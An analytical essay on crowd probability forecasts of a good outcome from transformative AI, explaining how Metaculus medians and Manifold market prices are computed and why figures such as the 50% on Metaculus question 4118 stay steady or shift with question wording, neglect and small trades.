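# Crowd forecasts of a good outcome from transformative AI: how stable they are and how question wording changes them

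## What is being forecast, and how does a platform turn many opinions into one number?

A crowd forecast of a good outcome from transformative AI is a group's estimate of the probability that such AI will turn out well for humanity. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasts come from websites where anyone can forecast, and others come from surveys of experts.

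The figures can look contradictory. Metaculus is a website that collects probabilities from the public. In Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition...* (2020), a question about the arrival of AI far more intelligent than people, the crowd's figure stood at 50.8% with 415 forecasters. Users of the same site put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%, with 168 forecasters, in a 2026 copy of Metaculus' question list. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

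Both figures could be sound, because they answer different questions. If people survive AGI but a small group uses it to rule them permanently, humanity has avoided extinction, yet few would call the transition positive. The extinction question also covers only the five years after AGI, while the other concerns AI far beyond human ability, which may come later. Because the two questions start from different events and may have drawn different forecasters, the 48 or so points left after subtracting both figures from 100% can't be read as the chance of survival in a bad world.

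Numbers like these come from three sources. Metaculus polls its users and scores their forecasts once the answer is known. Manifold runs betting markets in play money, called mana and written Ṁ. Survey researchers choose their respondents and question them directly. Each source uses a different calculation, which affects the result.

### Metaculus: a median that favours recent forecasts

Anyone can sign up for Metaculus and enter a probability, according to the company's *Less Noise, More Truth*. The site combines these entries into a single figure, the community prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers the forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest. Forecast n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. The site then takes the weighted median. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and picks the one at which the running total of weight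 passes half. Metaculus excludes forecasts by bots unless otherwise noted on the page.

Suppose five people forecast the chance of some catastrophe.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Order of arrival (n) | Weight (e^√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 1 (oldest) | 2.72 |
| Ben | 5% | 2 | 4.11 |
| Carla | 2% | 3 | 5.65 |
| Dev | 1% | 4 | 7.39 |
| Eva | 0.5% | 5 (newest) | 9.36 |

The plain mean is 13.7%, and nearly all of that comes from Ana's forecast. The plain median is Carla's 2%. For the weighted median, the weights add up to 29.2, so the halfway mark is 14.6. Eva's weight alone is below that mark, and adding Dev's brings the total above it, so the community prediction is Dev's 1%. If the same five people had arrived in the opposite order, it would have been 5%.

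If Ana had initially entered 99% instead of 60%, the mean would have been 21.5% and neither median would have changed. Metaculus intends this, describing its community prediction as fairly insensitive to outliers. Whether this is desirable depends on who the outlier is. *Metaculus and medians* relays a complaint that Metaculus users cannot choose how much to bet, so someone bluffing counts as much as an expert. The same critic grants that giving each user one vote and taking the median mostly keeps cranks from swaying the forecast. One compromise is the geometric mean of odds, which a Metaculus employee suggests in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* is probably better for yes-or-no questions. This method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. For the table above, it gives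 3.7%.

The choice between mean and median matters most for rare events. When most forecasts are near 1%, outlying forecasts can be much higher but only slightly lower, so the mean tends to be well above the median. When most are near 50%, outlying forecasts can be well above or well below the rest. At an earlier count of 387 forecasters, the Metaculus question on a positive transition had a median of 50.0% and a mean of 50.1%.

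The number of forecasters shown beside a figure overstates how many opinions have much influence on it, because the weights favor recent forecasts. With 400 current forecasts, the newest 26 hold half the total weight, and the newest counts for roughly 180 million times as much as the oldest. The weighting is designed so that about √N new or updated forecasts (20 out of 400) can substantially shift the figure on a question with N forecasters.

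Although Metaculus calls this weighting by time, *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* points out that a forecast loses weight when other people forecast after it, however long or short the interval. On a question with little activity, the newest forecast may be years old and still carry the most weight. Metaculus partly remedies this by withdrawing a forecast by default once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster reaffirms it. That period is about 14 months for the extinction question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which the user will_aldred (2024) wrote and which closes in January 2036. It is 28 years for the question on a positive transition, which closes in 2300.

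Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor the rest. Later forecasters can see it, so their answers are not independent of the crowd's. The community prediction does not give extra weight to people with good records. A separate figure, the "Metaculus Prediction", gave them more weight until the site retired it in November 2024.

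When a question has several possible answers, Metaculus's multiple-choice format requires each person's probabilities to sum to 100%. In a "question group", each answer is a separate question, so the medians need not sum to 100%.

### Manifold: a price that a formula sets

Traders on Manifold buy shares rather than entering probabilities. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a NO share does the reverse. If YES shares trade at Ṁ0.35, readers interpret that price as a 35% chance.

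Traders need not find one another, because they deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share and always quotes a price. One YES share and one NO share together are certain to pay Ṁ1, so the program can turn every Ṁ1 it receives into one of each without risk. In Manifold Markets' *Maniswap*, the basic version of the pricing rule keeps the product of the two pools constant:

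y × n = k

where y is the number of YES shares in the pool and n the number of NO shares. The market probability is

P = n / (y + n)

This formula follows from the first. Suppose a trader spends a tiny amount d on YES. The program adds d shares to each pool, then gives the trader x YES shares so that (y + d − x)(n + d) = yn. When d is very small, x is about d(y + n)/n, so the price per share, d/x, is about n/(y + n).

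In a market with 1,000 shares of each kind, the price is 1,000/2,000, or 50%, and k is 1,000,000. A trader now bets Ṁ500 on YES.

1. The program turns Ṁ500 into 500 YES and 500 NO shares, and each pool grows to 1,500.
2. With 1,500 NO shares in the pool, the product returns to 1,000,000 only if the YES pool falls to 1,000,000/1,500, or 666.7.
3. The trader receives the difference, 1,500 − 666.7 = 833.3 YES shares.
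4. The new price is 1,500/(666.7 + 1,500), or 69.2%.

She paid an average of Ṁ0.60 a share, but the price had risen to Ṁ0.69 by the end of her purchase. A trader who wants the most mana on average should keep buying until the price reaches her own probability, which is why the price carries information about traders' beliefs.

It also shows how a market price differs from a median. The 69% comes from one person's Ṁ500 bet rather than the middle of a set of opinions, and it stands until someone who disagrees bets against it. A bet of Ṁ333 on NO would bring the price back to 50%. The size of the pools matters as much as the size of the bet. With 10,000 shares of each kind, the same Ṁ500 would have moved the price only to 52.4%. One trader can therefore move the price a long way in a thinly funded market, whereas on Metaculus a lone forecaster among hundreds rarely shifts the median far.

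In March 2022, Manifold adopted a slightly more general rule for yes-or-no markets. According to its *Guide to Market Types*, the rule holds constant a weighted version of the product, y^p × n^(1−p), where p is the starting probability the market's creator chose. When p is one half, this gives the same prices as the plain product. Other values let a market open at, say, 10% with equal pools.

When a Manifold market has several answers, its creator decides whether their probabilities must sum to 100%. If they must, buying one answer automatically lowers the others. In a "Set" market, they don't have to, and each answer behaves like a separate yes-or-no market.

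In an ordinary market with exactly one winning answer, trading pushes the prices of all the answers toward a total of one dollar. *CS269I*, a set of university lecture notes on incentives in computer science, explains why. If three rival answers cost 40, 30 and 20 cents, anyone can buy one share of each for 90 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar, and buyers will keep doing this until the prices add up to a dollar. Independent answers don't offer this guaranteed profit, because several of them may come true, or none. A 20% in a market whose answers must sum to 100% is a share of a fixed total, so a reader cannot compare it with a 20% from a market of independent answers without checking the format.

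### Surveys and panels: chosen people, and a choice of formula

Survey researchers must also decide how to pool answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, represented each respondent's views on when an event would happen as a curve giving the probability that it had happened by each date. Two parameters, shape and scale, defined each curve, and the group's curve used the median of each across respondents. As a check, the paper also averaged the probabilities, which had been the original plan. In the 2019 data, the year at which the group reached 50% was nearly the same under both methods. However, the median method gave a steeper curve than a smoothing technique that assumed no particular shape. A steeper curve leaves less probability for very early and very late dates, so it helps to check the pooling method before quoting a survey's small probabilities.

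A panel is a group of people who are surveyed repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which each month polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* is based on the survey wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Because researchers know who is on a panel, they can tell whether a forecast changed because members changed their minds or because different people answered, which is hard to do on an open website.

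### Criteria, conditions and ranges

Resolution criteria are the rules that determine when a question is settled, who settles it, and which answer is correct. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. Its administrators can settle a yes-or-no question as Yes or No, as Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or as Annulled if the facts are clear but the question was faulty. Nobody receives a score for an Ambiguous or Annulled question. For a few very important questions, Metaculus names a "Resolution Council", a person or group with authority to decide. Metaculus advises question writers to ask about tangible facts rather than matters of opinion, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. "Will AI turn out well?" has the same defect unless the question writer defines "well", and two writers may define it differently and so ask about different futures.

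A conditional forecast is the probability of an event, assuming that something else happens first. In one Metaculus series, 329 forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of occurring would multiply the two and put the overall chance of near-extinction at 3%, not 30%. The extinction question above is also conditional, because the period it covers starts only once AGI exists.

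Platforms often show the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the forecasts, beside the central figure. For the positive transition, it ran from 22% to 70%, so forecasters did not agree on even odds, although the central figure was 50.8%. The range has a different meaning on questions about dates, because each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates and Metaculus combines those distributions. A wide range may then come from forecasters disagreeing or from all of them being equally unsure.

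A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. If one group gives a 70% chance that AI turns out well, and a similar group gives a 50% chance that it does not, the answers sum to 120% instead of 100%, and the wording probably explains some of the excess. Randomly assigning people to the two wordings helps rule out the possibility that the groups already held different views.

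### Three kinds of stability

A forecast is stable over time if the same question gets about the same answer at different dates. A change is not a flaw if there was news. Between two copies of Metaculus' question list, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI system moved from June 2028 to September 2027, while the number of forecasters rose only from about 1,700 to about 1,800. An unchanged forecast is harder to interpret, because forecasters may have weighed the news and found that it cancelled out, or they may have stopped looking. The number of people who recently updated their forecasts would help distinguish these two cases.

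A forecast is stable across wordings if similar people, asked about the same event in different ways at about the same time, give the same probability. Here a difference does count against the figures, because nothing in the world has changed between one wording and the next. The test only works if the event is the same, so the gap between 50.8% and 1% is not evidence of this kind of instability.

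Stability across crowds means that different groups give the same answer to an identically worded question. The median forecasts of AI researchers, Metaculus users and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments of short-range questions) may each change little from year to year but still differ widely from one another. Pooling the forecasts into one figure would not show which group is right, and the result would depend on how many people from each group took part.

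## How stable is the longest-running forecast of a good outcome?

Since 23 April 2020, Metaculus users have been forecasting whether the transition to advanced AI will be positive, in question 4118. Forecasting closes on 1 January 2300. The question's background text opens with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 suggestion that a superintelligence could end disease and poverty and give people indefinite lifespans. The copies of the page that preserve past forecasts do not include the resolution criteria, so they do not show who would judge the transition, when, or what would count as positive.

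### The forecast fell before it became steady

| Date | Community prediction | Number taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2021 | 65% | 109 forecasts |
| 21 January 2025 | 50.0% | 387 forecasters |
| Between January and October 2025 | 50.8% | 415 forecasters |
| 15 October 2025 | 50% | 451 forecasters |

The 65% comes from an undated list of search results, apparently from Metaforecast, a tool for searching forecasts across many sites (NunoSempere and ozziegooen, *Introducing Metaforecast*, 2021). The list probably dates from around 18 February 2021, because it has the same columns as a data file in a change to the tool's code from that day (NunoSempere, *Updated code to fetch and save all options*, 2021). The two exact dates in 2025 are when a search index recorded the page, so the figures could be slightly older. Metaculus listed 387 forecasters in January and 451 by October, so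 the copy with 415 dates from between those two records.

The forecast was steady during 2025, but it had lost 15 points in the four years before. Either forecasters became more pessimistic or more pessimistic people joined, and we can't tell which from the totals. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight, the first 109 forecasts would have held only about 0.005% of the total weight in January 2025 if nobody had revised them. The 50% forecast therefore came almost entirely from forecasts entered after early 2021.

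The same arithmetic makes the median's stability in 2025 more surprising. At least 64 people forecast for the first time between January and October. If few people withdrew, forecasts from those nine months made up at least 81% of the weight in October, so the median stayed the same even though it was based mostly on new forecasts.

### What a median of 50% can hide

A median can stay the same even when most of the crowd changes its mind, because outlying forecasts barely affect it. Suppose five people put the chance of a good outcome at 10%, 22%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Some news then alarms the pessimists and encourages the optimists, and the five now answer 2%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 99%. Four of the five have changed their forecasts, but the median is still 50%.

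In the copy of question 4118 with 415 forecasters, the range of 22% to 70% means that a quarter of the crowd, by weight, is at or below 22% and another quarter is at or above 70%. The odds of a good outcome are about 0.28 to 1 at 22% and 2.33 to 1 at 70%, roughly eight times as high. By Bayes' rule, someone at 22% should move to 70% only after seeing evidence that is about eight times more likely if the outcome will be good than if it will be bad.

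The median and mean are almost identical here because this disagreement is about equally large on both sides, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The comparison is more useful when the disagreement is lopsided. An early copy of will_aldred's question on extinction within five years of AGI had 70 forecasters, a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. If the lower half of the crowd gave 1% or less, the upper half must have averaged at least 25%. Quoting only the 1% leaves out a sizable group who think extinction is a serious possibility.

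A median can also stay almost the same while the probability of a disaster changes. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) had a median of 8.84 billion, and forecasters together gave a 3.0% chance that fewer than 5 billion people would be alive. By July 2025 the median was 8.85 billion, but the chance of fewer than 5 billion had fallen to 1.0%. Ten more people had forecast by then, so the drop could again reflect a change in who was forecasting.

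### Settled belief

The forecast on question 4118 may be steady because forecasters hold considered views that a year of AI news rarely changes. A forecaster might think the outcome depends on whether people can reliably control systems far more capable than themselves, and that she learned little about that from any product released in 2025.

Some evidence suggests that people expect to behave this way. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed about AI risk look for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. The median pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Participants expected one of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 to close only 1.2 points of that gap, about 5%. People who expect so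 small an effect from years of evidence have little reason to revise a long-range forecast every few months. But participants were predicting how much they would update, and they may be wrong.

The forecast has followed a similar pattern on another old Metaculus question, about whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe killed at least 10% of humanity within five years. It was 29% in August 2019, 22% in the list from about 2021, 28% in October 2025 and 25% on Metaculus in June 2026, when 468 people had taken part. The forecast on a speculative question can evidently stay within a fairly narrow range for years, well away from 50%.

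For question 4118, settled belief can only mean that the mix of opinions stayed about the same while the individual forecasters changed, because newer forecasts had most of the weight by October 2025. That could happen if Metaculus keeps attracting similar people with similar disagreements. The earlier drop from 65% suggests that this mix can also change.

### Retreat to 50%

Forecasters who can't tell what "positive" means, or who don't know how to estimate the probability, may enter 50% to mean "I don't know." If enough of them do this, the median will stay at 50% whatever happens in AI.

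A second Metaculus question appears to support this explanation. *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) is about whether transformative AI will lead to a single dominant power or a world with several powers. In copies from October 2024 and February 2025, the forecast was 50%, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 17% to 74%, and 54 people had taken part. This pattern is very close to that of question 4118, although the subject is different, so both forecasts may reflect people's difficulty with vague, distant questions more than their views on either subject.

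However, by November 2025 the singleton forecast on Metaculus had dropped to 33%, with 59 forecasters. The question's title was no clearer than before. The drop isn't strong evidence that people changed their minds, because in so small a crowd the five newest forecasts hold about 32% of the weight. Five newcomers who all answered below 17% could have lowered the median almost to 17% even if no one else changed their forecast. Default withdrawal may also have contributed, since it takes effect after about 13 months on this question and some forecasts from the opening in November 2023 may have lapsed.

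A third question also moved away from 50%. In the list from about 2021, forecasters gave a 51% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by at least 95%. The figure was 25% in October 2025 and 30% by June 2026. Question 4118 was at 65% early on, when its title was just as vague. Vague wording may move some people toward 50%, but it doesn't reliably keep the crowd's forecast there.

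The spread of answers also limits how much this explanation can account for. If nearly everyone had retreated to 50%, the middle half of the forecasts would be close to 50%. On question 4118, about half of the forecasts by weight were at 22% or lower, or at 70% or higher, and people who answer 15% or 80% are taking a view. They may still be reading the question differently. One person might call any future in which humanity survives positive, while another might require that nearly everyone be better off. The vague wording would then cause disagreement without pushing anyone toward 50%.

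Even so, I would not expect the median to be this steady if nobody's forecast were near the middle. If forecasts of 25% have 49% of the weight and forecasts of 70% have 51%, the median is 70%. Moving two points of weight to the lower group drops it to 25%. If forecasts of exactly 50% instead have 20% of the weight, the median stays at 50% as long as forecasts below 50% have more than 30% but less than 50% of the weight. Question 4118 had enough new forecasts in 2025 to change the balance between optimists and pessimists, yet its median moved by less than a point, so a cluster near 50% is likely.

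Some of the people in that cluster may believe the chances are even, and some may have no idea. Others may have seen the community prediction and entered something close to it, which would help keep it near 50%.

### Forecasts nobody updates

A forecast can also stay the same because nobody is looking at it. The clearest case on Metaculus is the question about human population five years after AGI, which can be compared with the site's median date for the first general AI system. That system must pass a demanding test that includes robotics tasks and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. A dash marks a copy without the figure.

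| Date of copy | Median AGI date | Population five years after AGI | Forecasters on population |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | – | 8.84 billion | 28 |
| July 2025 | – | 8.85 billion | 38 |
| Late October 2025 | – | 8.89 billion | 39 |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | 8.79 billion | 41 |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | – | – |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 8.79 billion | 41 |

The forecast date for AGI has moved repeatedly. It was 2040 on 31 October 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and about mid-2030 in February 2025. It had moved later, to August 2032, when Longterm Wiki, a site that keeps dated copies of pages about AI, saved the Metaculus question list in March 2026. It was February 2033 by June, and 8 November 2030 in the October 2026 copy on Metaculus. The number of comments on the question rose from 654 to 670 between the last two copies,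 which is consistent with their dates.

Between June and October, the spread of the forecast changed as well as the median. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2029 to June 2041 in June, and from March 2028 to October 2036 in October. The late end moved earlier by almost five years and the early end by only one, so forecasters had mainly lost confidence in very late dates. About 1,900 people were on the question, and shifting the crowd forecast substantially would take roughly 44 new or updated forecasts, so a good number of people were evidently paying attention.

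If AGI arrives in November 2030 instead of August 2032, "five years after AGI" comes 21 months sooner. The world currently adds around 70 million people a year, so a forecaster who changed nothing else should have lowered her population estimate by about 0.1 billion. But the October 2026 figure matched the March one to the nearest 0.01 billion. With 41 forecasters, a single revision would have carried nearly 9% of the weight, so even one or two people adjusting for the earlier date would probably have changed the last digit.

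The simpler explanation for the unchanged forecast is that people neglected the question, though they may have revised their estimates in ways that cancelled out. The number of forecasters also stayed at 41, and the page still had only the one comment it had in October 2025. At that time, Metaculus showed 39 forecasters and a forecast of 8.89 billion, and the two people who joined later may account for the fall to 8.79 billion.

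Forecasters were still active on some other questions on the site during these months. The expected top score for 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzle solving, rose from 91.4 in March to 96.5 in October as the number of forecasters grew from 724 to 755. At least one question about the world after AGI was also active. In the March copy, a question on universal basic income five years after AGI had 94 forecasters and showed a change of 10% within the week.

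Question 4118 gained at least 64 forecasters in nine months of 2025, whereas the population question gained none in seven months of 2026. Complete neglect is therefore a poor explanation for the steady 50%. But people may still be entering a forecast once and never returning to update it. The figure would then reflect what newcomers think on the day they visit, and wouldn't show how anyone responds to news. The closing date in 2300 makes it easier to leave a forecast untouched, because the default withdrawal period is 28 years and no forecast from 2020 will lapse automatically before 2048.

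The jump in the AGI date can't be used to test question 4118 directly, because it happened in 2026 and the question's last dated value is from October 2025. Even if the forecast stayed at 50% after the jump, that would not prove that forecasters were neglecting the question. Earlier AGI might leave less time for safety research, which is a reason for pessimism, but someone who already expected AGI in 2030 would have learned nothing from the crowd's change of date.

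### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of individual forecasts on question 4118 from the months before and after a large shift in the forecast AGI date. If many earlier forecasters returned after the news behind that shift and kept roughly the same probabilities, including some far from 50%, that would be evidence that their beliefs were settled. If almost none returned, we could infer little from the steady forecast about how anyone had weighed the news.

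Metaculus can collect part of this. *christian's Shortform* announced a feature that lets users reaffirm an old prediction, which shows that they returned and chose to keep their number. It also announced a public interface for downloading aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. Aggregates could fill in the missing years between the 65% and 50% forecasts, but they can't show whether a particular person came back.

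To identify a retreat to 50%, Metaculus would need to publish the full distribution of forecasts and look for a spike at exactly 50%. Return visits alone would not be enough, because a person can return and reaffirm a guess. Metaculus could then give the people who entered 50% a version of the question with precise criteria for "positive." Those who had chosen 50% because they didn't understand the question should move higher or lower, while those who think the chances are even under those criteria should stay at 50%. To find out how many had followed the crowd, the site could hide the community prediction from a random half of new forecasters and compare the size of the spike in the two groups.

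## Do two platforms give the same answer to the same question?

The forecast on question 4118 comes only from Metaculus, so its steadiness in 2025 doesn't show whether another crowd would agree. A better test is to compare the forecasts that Metaculus and Manifold users have made of the same five possible futures, which the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak described and named in *Five Worlds of AI*.

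In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon. AI still replaces some jobs and improves productivity, but it disappoints people the way nuclear power did.

In both Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and it remains a tool. In Futurama it reduces poverty and gives more people access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia it expands surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite. It also makes oppression easier by replacing human subordinates, who can refuse orders, with machines that won't.

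In both Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI improves itself without human data or hardware and pursues its own goals, much like a new species. In Singularia, the AIs are benevolent and give people unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, which is named after an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, they are hostile or indifferent to humans, who go extinct.

Futurama and Singularia are the good worlds, and AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse are the bad ones. AI-Fizzle is neither, because the *AI Fizzle* entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, defines it as the futures in which nobody creates transformative AI.

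Aaronson and Barak did not assign probabilities to their five worlds. They took the idea of five worlds from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, whose worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures. Aaronson and Barak's worlds are extreme cases that can mix, and humanity could move from one to another. They also say that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. Forecasters still have to divide 100% probability among the five worlds.

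### Three forecasts of the five worlds

Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* opened on 22 January 2024 and is due to settle on 1 January 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is due to settle according to the opinion of the site's moderators in 2150. A user called tailcalled runs another Manifold market on the same worlds, *Which AI future will we get?*, and promises to try to settle it in 2150 too.

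| World | Metaculus (230 forecasters) | Manifold, moderators decide (77 traders) | Manifold, tailcalled decides (69 traders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| Both good worlds | 47% | 74% | 55% |
| Both good worlds, leaving out AI-Fizzle | 53% | 82% | 59% |

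The good worlds add up to 47% on Metaculus and 74% in the moderators' market, a gap of 27 points. Leaving out AI-Fizzle gives the chance of a good outcome if transformative AI arrives, and it widens the gap slightly.

The two crowds differ much less about what kind of AI to expect. AI that remains a tool (Futurama plus AI-Dystopia) gets 52% on Metaculus and 45% in the moderators' market. AI that acts on its own (Singularia plus Paperclipalypse) gets 37% and 45%. The crowds disagree mostly about whether either kind would turn out well. On Metaculus, the good world gets 52% of the total for tool-like AI (Futurama) and 55% of the total for autonomous AI (Singularia), both close to the 50.8% on question 4118. In the moderators' market, those shares are 80% and 84%.

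tailcalled's market matches the moderators' market on Futurama and AI-Dystopia to the nearest point. For autonomous AI, though, the good world gets only 39% of the probability, compared with 84%. So two markets on the same site, with the same five answers and the same settlement year, give nearly opposite forecasts of what autonomous AI would do to people.

### Where the Metaculus figures come from

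The Metaculus figures appear to be medians that the site has rescaled to total 100%. Dividing 10, 23, 21, 17 and 14 by their sum, 85, gives exactly the five percentages in the table. An older copy of the question, with 195 forecasters, fits the same pattern if its medians were 23, 24, 15, 10 and 6, which total 78.

Each person's probabilities add up to 100%, but the medians can add up to less when people disagree. Suppose three people assign probabilities to three worlds, and each gives 60% to a different world and 20% to each of the other two. The median for every world is 20%, so the medians total 60%, and rescaling them to total 100% raises each to 33%. If two of these worlds are good, their rescaled medians add up to 67%. But the three people's own totals for the good worlds are 80%, 80% and 40%, with a median of 80%.

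The medians on Metaculus were 23% for Futurama and 17% for Singularia, which add up to 40%, and rescaling raised this total to 47%. The 47% is therefore not the median probability of a good world. If Metaculus had offered "Futurama or Singularia" as one answer, the figure could have been higher or lower.

The Metaculus forecast has also changed over time.

| Forecasters on Metaculus | AI-Fizzle | Paperclipalypse | Both good worlds | Both good worlds, leaving out AI-Fizzle |
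|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 29.5% | 7.7% | 44% | 62% |
| 220 | 12% | 18.1% | 47% | 53% |
| 230 | 11.8% | 16.5% | 47% | 53% |

On Metaculus, the total for the good worlds rose by three points between the copies with 195 and 220 forecasters. But the chance of a good outcome if transformative AI arrives fell by nine points, because AI-Fizzle lost more than half its probability and Paperclipalypse gained the most. Someone following only the total for the good worlds would have thought the crowd had become slightly more optimistic.

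Metaculus's weighting could have produced this change without anyone revising a forecast. If nobody revised or withdrew, the 25 people who joined between those two copies held about 61% of the weight, which was enough to set the medians if they broadly agreed with each other.

### How far a few hundred mana can move a price

tailcalled's market has moved much more. Four copies survive, and their order follows from the number of traders and the total amount traded, both of which rise over time.

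| Copy | Total traded | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Both good worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 44 traders | Ṁ2,655 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% | 41% |
| Manifold, 51 traders | Ṁ3,275 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% | 55% |
| Manifold, 55 traders | Ṁ3,626 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% | 72% |
| Manifold, 69 traders | Ṁ5,804 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 55% |

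The copies with 51 and 55 traders are probably less than half a year apart. Both offer new users a bonus marked "S", apparently for Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Manifold announced Sweepcash in September 2024 and discontinued it in February 2025, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025).

Between those two copies, the good worlds rose from 55% to 72% while traders exchanged only Ṁ351, or about $3.50 at the early-2024 price of Ṁ100 to the dollar. Most of the rise came from a fall in AI-Fizzle, from 20% to 0.7%. Excluding AI-Fizzle, the good worlds' share rose only from 69% to 73%, so traders had mainly become more confident that AI would matter. A later buyer objected that 1.2%, apparently the price of AI-Fizzle at the time, was "just so low", and spent Ṁ4 on YES shares.

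By the copy with 69 traders, Paperclipalypse had risen from 9% to 30% and Singularia had fallen from 34% to 19%. Traders had exchanged another Ṁ2,178, about $22 at the same rate. The good worlds again totaled 55%, as in the copy with 51 traders, but the price of extinction had nearly doubled since then.

Some of these changes may reflect news about AI, but the sums traded are small enough that one or two people could have caused any of them. The moderators' market is also sensitive to small trades. Between a copy of its Manifold page with 73 traders and the one with 77, Singularia fell from 43% to 38% and Futurama rose from 30% to 36% on only Ṁ137 of trading, while the total for the good worlds rose by one point. One purchase of Ṁ2,000, probably of Singularia shares, accounts for about a fifth of all trading in that market.

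A mistaken price would matter less if other traders soon corrected it. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price five points by buying YES shares, lower it five points by buying NO shares, or leave it alone. Their bets contained no information, so full correction would have closed the ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, and 5.9 points after 60 days in the markets that had not settled.

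Corrections were faster in busier markets. Within a week, traders undid 33% of the change made by the experimenters' bet in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. The gap was larger when markets were compared by the amount traded in the day before the bet, with 51% undone in markets with more trading and 19% in those with less. These comparisons don't show that activity caused the faster corrections, because the experimenters couldn't randomly assign how busy a market was.

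The five-worlds markets have fairly many traders compared with the markets in the experiment, which averaged 27. But they attract little trading, and they settle in 2150. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would not settle by the end of 2025, noting that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. Corrections in the five-worlds markets could therefore be slower than the experiment suggests.

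Their model of a market helps explain why. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, trading undid only about 40% of a five-point change in the price, however long it continued. With more traders, and so more money to bet against the change, the price recovered further. It recovered less when traders gave the price more weight relative to their own opinions, and not at all when they ignored their own opinions. The price was harder to move when all the traders agreed on the probability from the start. Forecasters disagree widely about the five worlds and have little outside evidence to check a price against, and both conditions let a mistaken price last.

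However, when Metaculus had a question on the same event, Manifold traders undid 47% of the price change within a week, compared with 23% when it did not, although the difference was only weakly significant. Another forecast may give traders a reason to doubt the market price. The description of the moderators' market mentions the Metaculus question, yet the market's total for the good worlds is 27 points higher than that of Metaculus.

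None of the four copies of tailcalled's market shows a current price. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a later list of tailcalled's markets, shows 117 traders and a volume of about 22,000 for this market. That volume is nearly four times the total in the latest copy.

### Settling a market by its own price

In the market's description, tailcalled calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". tailcalled plans to use the market's own probabilities as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on because each expects the others to choose it, but may depart from them if they seem mistaken or manipulated. In an edge case, tailcalled may split the payout among several worlds.

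This changes what a trader should bet on. Suppose she thinks there is a probability c that tailcalled will pay each share its closing price, and that otherwise tailcalled will judge by the facts. For her, a YES share is worth

c × (expected closing price) + (1 − c) × (probability that the event happens)

If she puts extinction at 10%, expects a closing price of 30% and sets c at 80%, a share is worth 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10, or Ṁ0.26, to her. She should buy at Ṁ0.20, even though that price is twice her own estimate of the probability of extinction. Her purchase raises the price, and the next trader may take the higher price as a sign of where the market will close.

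If c is 100%, the formula no longer depends on the facts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". One apparent success is a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. Its organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and it later proved correct on 75% of the results. The paper does not count this as support for the method, because the traders had expected the replications to determine their payouts. Traders in tailcalled's market, by contrast, have known from the description that the market price may determine theirs.

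*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a market that pays people according to a final forecast and, under some conditions, can still reward honesty.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and enter a probability once.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
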